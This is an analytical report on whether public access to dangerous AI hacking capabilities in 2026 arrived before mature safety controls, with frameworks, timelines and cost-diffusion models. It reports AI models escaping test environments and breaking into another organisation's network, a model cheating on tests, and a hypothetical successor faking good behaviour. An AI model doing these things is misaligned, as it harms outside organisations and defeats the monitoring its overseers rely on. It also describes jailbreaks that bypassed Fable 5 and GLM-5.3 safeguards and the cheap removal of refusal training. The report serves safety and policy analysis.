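# Does mass access to AI capabilities arrive only after safety techniques mature?

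## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

AI models keep gaining abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to design a virus. Many plans and forecasts assume that safety techniques for controlling such an ability will mature before mass access to it arrives. Mass access means that a person with ordinary money and skill can use the ability without anyone vetting them. The assumption can be tested by comparing the date when the safety techniques matured with the date when mass access arrived.

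The spread of one AI capability, finding and exploiting software flaws, is well documented. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but not to the general public. On 9 June Anthropic opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with filters meant to block hacking requests. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it would delay the public download for two weeks of safety work. The download was available by late September, and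 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits (working attacks on a flaw) without human help. In about five months, access to this capability had expanded from a few dozen chosen organisations to anyone with suitable hardware.

Whether safety came first in this case depends on how one defines access and control, and on what kind of claim one takes the assumption to be.

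### Hosted, closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed, and the public can use it only as a hosted model, through a service run by the developer or another company. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The hosted and open-weight categories overlap because companies also host open-weight models. For example, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

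A host can detect misuse, repair its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic used several of these powers in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the US government responded to the finding with export controls that barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for all users. It then trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and access returned on 1 July.

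Z.ai could do none of this for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. A classifier runs alongside the model on the host's machines, so anyone who downloads only the weights can run the model without it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is built into the weights, but AISI notes that anyone who holds them can often reverse it easily. Releasing weights cannot be undone, because even if the original file is deleted, other people can keep copies, pass them on and run them unmonitored. Axios reported that Z.ai conceded it would have no control over how people modified or used the model.

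Open weights also have advantages. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and some safety research requires access to the weights. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in the summer of 2026, it used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, because guardrails prevented leading US models from helping.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that access comes after safety may be descriptive, meaning that working controls for dangerous capabilities have arrived before public access. It may also be a causal claim that developers delay access because safety work is unfinished, so slower safety work would mean later access. Or it may be a normative claim that developers should delay access until safety work is done, whether or not they do.

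One of these readings can be true while another is false. Safety might arrive first by luck, if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, sets the release dates. The norm can be right even if nobody follows it, and it matters most then. In its April announcement, Anthropic accepted the norm but doubted the description. It said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models like Mythos Preview to everyone, but it also predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". A developer's promise to wait is therefore weak evidence about when the public will get a capability, unless every developer close behind makes the same promise and keeps it.

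### Four dates and two formulas

The date a capability arrives depends on what counts as having it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates discovering a flaw from developing an exploit for it, and the two can arrive at different times. When Anthropic examined the flaws that Fable 5 had identified for the Amazon researchers, it found that several weaker models could identify them too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), produced with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), however, tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of them, while the best models did on about 20. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network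 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The date for open weights would therefore be earlier if the threshold were the network attack than if it were the browser exploits.

Once the threshold is fixed, four dates matter:

- *T*<sub>first</sub>, when the first developer has a model with the capability. The announcement usually has to stand in for it, although Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then.
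- *T*<sub>hosted</sub>, when anyone can use such a model through a hosted service. Trusted access, in which vetted users get a model with some safeguards lifted, does not count.
- *T*<sub>open</sub>, when anyone can download the weights of such a model.
- *T*<sub>control</sub>, when a mature control is in place.

The second date is debatable because, if Fable 5's filters work, the public received the model on 9 June without its hacking ability. The launch date still makes sense to use, because from that day only the safeguards could keep unvetted users from using that ability.

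The open-weight lag is the time from the first closed model at a given level to the first open-weight model at that level:

open-weight lag = *T*<sub>open</sub> − *T*<sub>first</sub>

This assumes that a closed model reached the capability first, as has usually happened. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same idea to test scores, counting the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates of this lag made in 2026 range from about three to seven months, depending on the test and the model.

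The safety margin in time compares access with control:

safety margin = *T*<sub>access</sub> − *T*<sub>control</sub>

The claim holds for a capability when the margin is positive. Here *T*<sub>access</sub> is either *T*<sub>hosted</sub> or *T*<sub>open</sub>, and each route needs its own control date, because a filter on a company's servers does nothing for a downloaded copy. Take an invented capability with these dates:

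| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| First developer's closed model has the capability | 0 |
| A control for hosted use withstands attack | 120 |
| Public hosted access begins | 180 |
| An open-weight model reaches the same level | 270 |
| A control that survives download and alteration appears | 450 |

The open-weight lag is 270 days. For hosted access, the margin is 180 − 120 = +60 days, so safety came first by two months. For open weights, it is 270 − 450 = −180 days, so for half a year anyone could use the capability without an effective control. An observer on day 200 would have called the claim true. The hosted control worked as well after day 270 as before, but the people it stopped could now use the open weights instead. If nobody ever devises a control that still works after the weights are downloaded, the last row has no date and the shortfall grows every day.

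### When is a control mature?

Most of the disagreement about a real case will be over *T*<sub>control</sub>. A control is mature when it exists, holds under determined attack, and is in force at every provider from which people can get the capability.

The test of whether safeguards exist is easy to pass. Fable 5 had classifiers on its first day. For Z.ai's GLM-5.3, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. By this test alone, safety kept up with access on both routes.

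The two models differ in how well they resist attack. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the gap is very large. Fable 5's record is harder to judge. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an input that unlocks most of the help a model's safeguards should block. But Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing, and the US government acted on the Amazon bypass within three days of launch. Anthropic regards that bypass as minor, because it exposed nothing that weaker models could not do. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any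 model fully jailbreak-proof. If so, hosted controls would never mature under a standard of "no bypass at all". If the standard is "no universal jailbreak", Fable 5 still met it on 30 June, when Anthropic reported that no one had found one.

The requirement that a control cover every provider is the strictest of the three, and a developer can meet the other two while another provider causes this one to fail. A provider with weak safeguards matters only if its model has the capability in question. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop UK AISI and CAISI from using it to attempt exploits, but it could not produce the most serious kind, so it did not breach the control of that capability. If Fasano and colleagues are right about what GLM-5.3 can do, that model did breach it, and on this test the margin for Mythos-level exploit building turned negative when Z.ai published the weights, however well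 Fable 5's filters were working.

So the same events support "safety was ready", "safety was ready on one company's service" and "safety was not ready". The last verdict is the relevant one for a claim about *mass* access, because an attacker can choose the least guarded provider. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits, for about $1,000 per release. That meets the "ordinary money" part of the definition of mass access. It is weaker evidence that ordinary skill is enough, since a research group ran the experiment.

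### Misuse and loss of control

So far "safety" has meant stopping people from misusing a model. A second danger is that the model itself acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and loss of control is the extreme case. Developers counter misuse by keeping bad actors away from the dangerous capability. To counter misalignment, they try to train the model to have the right goals, and then watch and restrict it as a company might an untrusted employee. Some tools, especially monitoring, serve both purposes.

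Protections against misuse can be mature while control over the model's own behavior is not, and vice versa. Anthropic sells Fable 5's underlying model to vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking filters lifted. Lifting them removes a protection against misuse but doesn't change the model's own tendencies, which is why the company measured alignment separately. Even a perfect filter on users' requests would not stop a model from misbehaving during ordinary work. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions, a separate problem from its compliance with hackers' requests.

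For loss of control, the relevant date also changes, because the danger can begin at *T*<sub>first</sub>. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Vetting the public would not have prevented this, because the model was still under test. A control that matures just before public release may therefore be too late. Mass access adds to the danger because more people run the model, and some of them will supervise it badly.

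### What would count as evidence?

Safety margins determine whether the description is true. A margin is negative if anyone could use a dangerous capability before a control was ready, even if little harm followed. A single clear case of a negative margin refutes the claim that safety *always* comes first. Testing the weaker claim that it *usually* does requires a tally of capabilities chosen for how dangerous they are, without regard to how they turned out. The tally can't include capabilities that have not yet reached the public, because they have no access date.

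The best evidence for the causal reading would be a developer that holds back a finished, profitable model, names the missing safeguard, and releases the model once that safeguard passes its tests. Anthropic's conduct between April and June fits this fairly well, but there were other causes. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, and limited computing capacity shaped how Anthropic offered it to subscribers. The planned release may also have sped up the safety work, since Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. But Z.ai decided in advance to wait two weeks, and simple attacks defeated the safeguards it then released.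 That looks more like a scheduled pause than a release that depended on the safety work succeeding.

Dates alone can't settle whether access should wait for safety techniques to mature, because that depends on the benefits and harms of waiting. The case for waiting is strongest for open weights, where a mistake is permanent. Waiting can also help before any control is mature, by giving defenders time to repair their systems, a period that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. But it also deprives defenders and ordinary users of a useful tool, and a less careful developer may release an equivalent anyway. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that early access does as much harm as people feared. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that even an open-weight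 Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble without transforming it. By the end of October, after a run of critical software flaws had been revealed, Lambert still largely held this view but admitted to being nervous about it. A surge in successful attacks traced to open-weight models would strengthen the case for waiting, and a long quiet period would weaken it, but neither would change whether mass access or mature safety techniques came first.

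## Why do some people expect safety to come first?

Some people expect safety to come first because only a few companies can build the most capable models, and those companies can hold a model back until they have made it safe. Others expect companies that sell unsafe products to be sued and lose customers, or think AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. People who disagree think safety has to follow access, because developers discover a model's faults by letting many people use it.

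### GPT-2, an early attempt to hold a model back

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, and published a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model but hoped that a delay would give the field time to discuss the dangers.

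| Date in 2019 | What the public could download |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI's version with 124 million weights |
| May | OpenAI's version with 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI's version with 774 million |
| 22 August | An outside replica of the full-size model |
| 5 November | OpenAI's full version, with 1.5 billion |

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, made the replica and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. The public therefore had a model of this size after six months, and people could already get something similar when OpenAI made its last staged release.

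While OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, outside researchers measured how credible readers found the model's text and tested whether extremists could adapt it. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. When it released the full version, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and hoped that other developers would learn from the experiment. The claim that safety comes first failed in this case, because no mature control existed when the replica appeared. But little harm followed, perhaps because the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

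### Tying release to safeguards

OpenAI decided each stage of GPT-2's release as it went along. Since 2023, companies have tried to state their conditions in advance. Under the commitments Karnofsky (2024) describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even development, until they are.

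Karnofsky, who helped devise these policies and later joined Anthropic, gives an example about weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, a capability that triggers the need for more protection. In his example, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice could give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release or keep the model.

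Nobody can test whether a model helps novices build a weapon by having them try to build a real one. Developers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and if it does poorly, they infer that it is still far from being able to provide that help. They can also act when a model gets close to that ability, which leaves time to prepare.

This is the best argument for the claim because it makes the date of access depend on the date of control. However long the safety work takes, the release comes after it.

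Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted policies along these lines. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development too.

There is good evidence that these policies change what companies do. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated that level of protection in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities.

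The case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused work on it. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking, so new safeguards did precede release, as the framework requires. But the release came less than four weeks after the first public warning. In between, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*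 (Constantin, 2026). Because OpenAI can revise the framework while applying it, the framework offers weaker assurance than its wording suggests.

It has also proved hard to tell when a tripwire has been crossed. In its review of the first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. A company under more commercial pressure might, given the same doubt, decide not to apply them, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss how the old policy gave even Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold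 crossed.

Competition is a bigger problem for the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's explanation that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the head of Google DeepMind had voiced a similar concern about slowing down without regulation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

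Critics in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post objected that if a company can change its pledge to pause whenever it likes, it hasn't committed to pausing. Some had understood the pledge as binding and felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. Karnofsky answered that the policies were always supposed to work mainly by shaping regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. That is a fair defence of the policies, but it weakens the case for expecting safety to come first, because if-then commitments could ensure that only once governments made them compulsory, and governments moved slowly. Karnofsky had also warned in 2024 that as capabilities became cheaper to produce, more developers would enter and would be less likely to all follow the same practices. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, with safeguards that simple attacks defeated, fits that warning.

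### Do companies pay for unsafe models?

Companies may also make their models safe out of self-interest, since accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of self-driving cars in *AI as Normal Technology*. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the market leader. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes.

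A car crash, however, is easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do and market pressure has arguably not made companies careful. They also describe older races to the bottom in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, which happened because companies could leave others to bear the costs of poor safety. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear the costs.

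Misuse of AI resembles social media more than cars in this respect. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be the developer's customer, and investigators may never learn which model was used. The criminal is a customer but has no reason to complain. Paying customers mostly notice misuse safeguards when a filter blocks legitimate work, and Karnofsky lists their complaints and requests for exemptions among the burdens of running Anthropic's classifiers. Hugging Face's investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model because filters had blocked their work. Customer pressure does discourage bad answers, but it can also discourage protections for third parties.

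Liability could give developers a reason to delay a release until its safeguards work, if courts made them pay for harm their users cause. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues against this. The law normally holds the person who misuses a general-purpose tool responsible, rather than the toolmaker, and Howard wants to keep that rule for AI. A developer protected by it has less reason to wait.

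OpenAI's own accident shows that concern for reputation can push a company to spend more on safety, but that the push may come late. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's network. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then made a new monitoring system compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. That is a large expense, but OpenAI accepted it after its model had harmed an outsider, and the claim that safety comes first requires companies to accept such expenses beforehand.

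### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI enters high-stakes work slowly, which would leave time to make it safe. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is that people struggle to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when the company tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators slow adoption further.

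Even where errors matter less, people need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

All this evidence concerns adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish from availability. Mass access is a matter of availability. An attacker needs no regulator's approval and can tolerate a tool that usually fails if each attempt is cheap. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. No hospital would buy a diagnostic tool that failed that often, but a criminal could run the model again.

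Attackers need time to learn new skills and change their habits, which might help explain why Lambert saw so little difference in the weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. But defenders need time too. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI for good reasons may also be slow to replace old software, and then the lag between availability and adoption helps whoever adopts first.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect safeguards inside models to close that gap. They consider these safeguards inherently brittle, because a request for a persuasive email may not contain enough information to show whether the user is marketing a product or stealing passwords. They would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers, better detection of software flaws, and screening of the materials for biological weapons. Some of these defences have developed over decades against human attackers. If they remain effective,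 society could be fairly safe when a capability spreads, even though nobody can control the model itself. That is a serious reason for optimism, but it depends on old defences keeping up with attacks that AI makes easier, and evidence of slow adoption does not establish that they will.

They make a similar argument about models that act against their developers' intentions. An organisation would let a system make important decisions only after it had performed reliably in less critical work, so a badly behaved system would fail early, while it could do little harm. The Hugging Face break-in is a small counterexample, because the model harmed another organisation before anyone had given it a job.

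### Does wide access make AI safer?

After GPT-2, OpenAI came to favour releasing models gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it explained that its caution in 2019 suited a world in which very powerful AI arrives in a single leap. It now expects a series of steps, and thinks that people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. On this view, some access has to come before safety techniques mature, because testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try. The Amazon researchers' way around Fable 5's safeguards is the sort of fault OpenAI has in mind.

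OpenAI has also described learning in this way from use inside the company. It replayed tasks in which a model had taken actions its developers did not want, with a new monitoring system running. The system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This is direct evidence that use leads to better controls. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so the example supports starting with a small group at least as well as opening a model to everyone.

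Howard takes a more radical position and argues for open weights. Most people are not malicious, and experts in computer security or biological weapons could use the full power of the best models to find and counter threats. Direct access to the weights also lets researchers study how a model works and alter it, which a chat service doesn't allow. Howard also argues that restricting access would fail, because determined people could steal the weights or train a model themselves, and that it would give the few companies with full access dangerous power over everyone else.

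Open weights have produced safety knowledge. For example, because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, researchers could show how cheaply anyone could remove its safety training. But Meta could not use that finding to repair the copies already in circulation, so such lessons help only if people act on them elsewhere, such as in laboratories or software. Howard accepts that this may take a lot of work, and says that securing all benchtop DNA printers would be "a big job" if someone could make a dangerous pathogen on one. Karnofsky says that some risks could justify tighter control of a closed model but not forgoing the benefits of open weights, while more serious risks may rule out an open release.

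*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for early release out of concern about loss of control. The main concern is that during a delay, staff can use the unreleased model to develop its successor, and if the model has the wrong goals, it may pass them on. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour or escape, and it may be too late to intervene. A long delay also leaves the public and policymakers unaware of how capable AI has become. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It applies this to Anthropic's Mythos, which the public still could not use four months after staff began using it.

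The post estimates that delay reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that, because society would be less prepared for later capabilities. It also argues that the case for refusing biological requests is stronger than the case for refusing hacking requests, since refusing biological requests hinders defenders less. Perhaps the biggest drawback it identifies is that rivals could use a released model to speed up their own research, leaving less time for safety work.

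The July break-in came shortly after the post and fits the concern it raised about unreleased models. But the break-in does not show that releasing the model sooner would have helped, and monitoring during the tests would have addressed the problem more directly. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after public release. A company can put the protections for the first two stages in place without giving the public earlier access.

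## How does a capability spread after one developer reaches it?

After one developer reaches a capability, others can get it by training a comparable model, which becomes cheaper every year, or by copying or renting an existing one. Training costs limit how many organisations could build such a model. The public usually gets the capability sooner than you would expect from those costs, because it is enough for one of these organisations to publish its model's weights.

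### A model of falling training costs

The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to work out how such falling costs affect the spread of AI.

A developer invests *i* dollars in computing, which buys a budget of *b* operations:

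*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)

The function *f*<sub>h</sub> is the price performance of hardware, or how much computing the money buys. The developer uses those operations to train a model with performance *p*, such as its accuracy on a test:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*)

The function *f*<sub>a</sub> is algorithmic efficiency, or how well the training method turns computing into performance. Combining the two steps gives:

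*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Training AI models becomes more efficient over time, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. This has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less, and a performance effect, because a given investment buys more performance. If costs fall to a quarter of what they were, a developer with $25 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million, and a developer with $100 million can train one that would have cost $400 million.

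Pilz and colleagues suppose that a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. A large AI company reaches that threshold first, and a smaller company follows. Eventually an individual can afford the capability too, but by then the large company has moved far ahead.

The model therefore predicts that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first, so a few companies can test for it and alert governments while nobody else has it. It also predicts that others will reach the same threshold later, as the cost falls. Until then, the leader can use its better AI model for defence, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to the maintainers of critical software.

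When a leading developer spends more, it reaches a capability threshold sooner, but the date when a small developer can afford to reach it does not change. Higher spending therefore lengthens the warning before the capability spreads. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How long does the cost take to fall?

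Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to train and that the cost of matching its performance falls by a factor of four each year.

| Time after the first model | Cost of equal performance |
|---|---|
| 0 years | $100 million |
| 1 year | $25 million |
| 2 years | $6.25 million |
| 3 years | $1.56 million |
| 3.3 years | $1 million |

In general, if the cost starts at *C*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches *C* after

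*t* = log(*C*<sub>0</sub>/*C*) / log *r*

years. Here that is log 100 / log 4, or about 3.3 years.

The fourfold rate is close to a common older estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives yearly improvements of about 1.3 times for hardware and three times for algorithms, or about 3.9 times combined. But the algorithmic figure is based on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

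Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found a fall of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025. Its author expected about 20 times over the following year. Combining these figures with hardware that improves 1.3 times a year gives the following times:

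| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in cost | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 2.6× | 4.8 years |
| 3× (older estimate) | 3.9× | 3.4 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 13× | 1.8 years |
| 20× (MIRI author's expectation) | 26× | 1.4 years |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 65× | 1.1 years |

These estimates are shaky, partly because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, which leaves researchers few models to compare. In the MIRI analysis, the rate ranged from about 2× a year at one capability level to about 30,000× at another. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Many also use less computing in training but more when they answer a question.

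The gains may also be smaller for developers with small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with computing power. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computing power. If most progress is like this, a newcomer with $1 million gains less from it than the leader does. However, Ho notes that the paper extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the models it draws conclusions about, and that it leaves out improvements in training data, which may explain much of the progress.

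### When the model's predictions fail

Early warning depends on the leading developer noticing what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a dangerous capability may become apparent only after the public has the model. The leading developer may also not be the first to reach a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A specialised biological model could therefore become dangerous with a modest amount of computing, and with no large company ahead of it to give warning.

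The leader's advantage also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is of little use. Similarly, once a model can do everything a particular attack requires, a better model adds little, and other developers catch up.

Developers can delay the spread by keeping their methods secret, which leaves outsiders with a worse *f*<sub>a</sub>, so they need more money for the same result. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The delay seems to be months rather than years. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and that several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning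 model within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others work out its methods and close the gap.

Even a long warning may be of little use if attack is much easier than defence. Software maintainers can fix a flaw once a leading model finds it, but a very capable protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities, or restrict access to the laboratory equipment and materials needed to use them.

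### Routes that need no training by the user

The basic version of the model assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice they have other options, including downloading a rival's model, using a hosted one, or stealing the weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the date when someone gets a capability as the earliest date among these routes:

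*T* = min(*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, ...)

An extra route to a capability can bring access forward even if none of the others gets faster. In Commey's model, each route has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, independent of the others. If one route would take two years on average, adding a second one like it cuts the average wait to one year. Real routes are less independent, because a stolen or distilled model may become the basis of an open release.

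Different people also have different routes to a capability. A state agency may be able to steal weights, but a petty criminal or a small hospital's security staff can't. Commey points out that restricting a model may therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers. Mass access depends on the routes open to ordinary people, which are downloads and hosted services.

#### A rival's open release

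Once one developer can afford to match a model and is willing to publish the weights, the public can get the capability before training is cheap enough for individuals. In the worked example, the cost of training halves in six months, so a rival with $50 million can then afford to match the first model. If it trains and publishes its model promptly, anyone can download a model that someone with $1 million could not have afforded to train for nearly three more years. The actual lag has been similar, with Epoch AI estimating an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

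The date also depends on whether developers choose to publish, and their choices change. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho describes how Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after its competitor DeepSeek succeeded with open weights. One company's change of policy may matter little while others keep publishing. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Alibaba previewed a model of similar size three days after Kimi K3's launch and promised to release its weights too.

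If all of today's leading developers stopped publishing, falling costs would gradually bring in other developers who might still publish, as Karnofsky warned. In the example, anyone with $25 million could match the original model after a year, and anyone with $1 million could match it after 3.3 years. An agreement among a few companies not to publish could therefore only delay mass access.

#### Distillation

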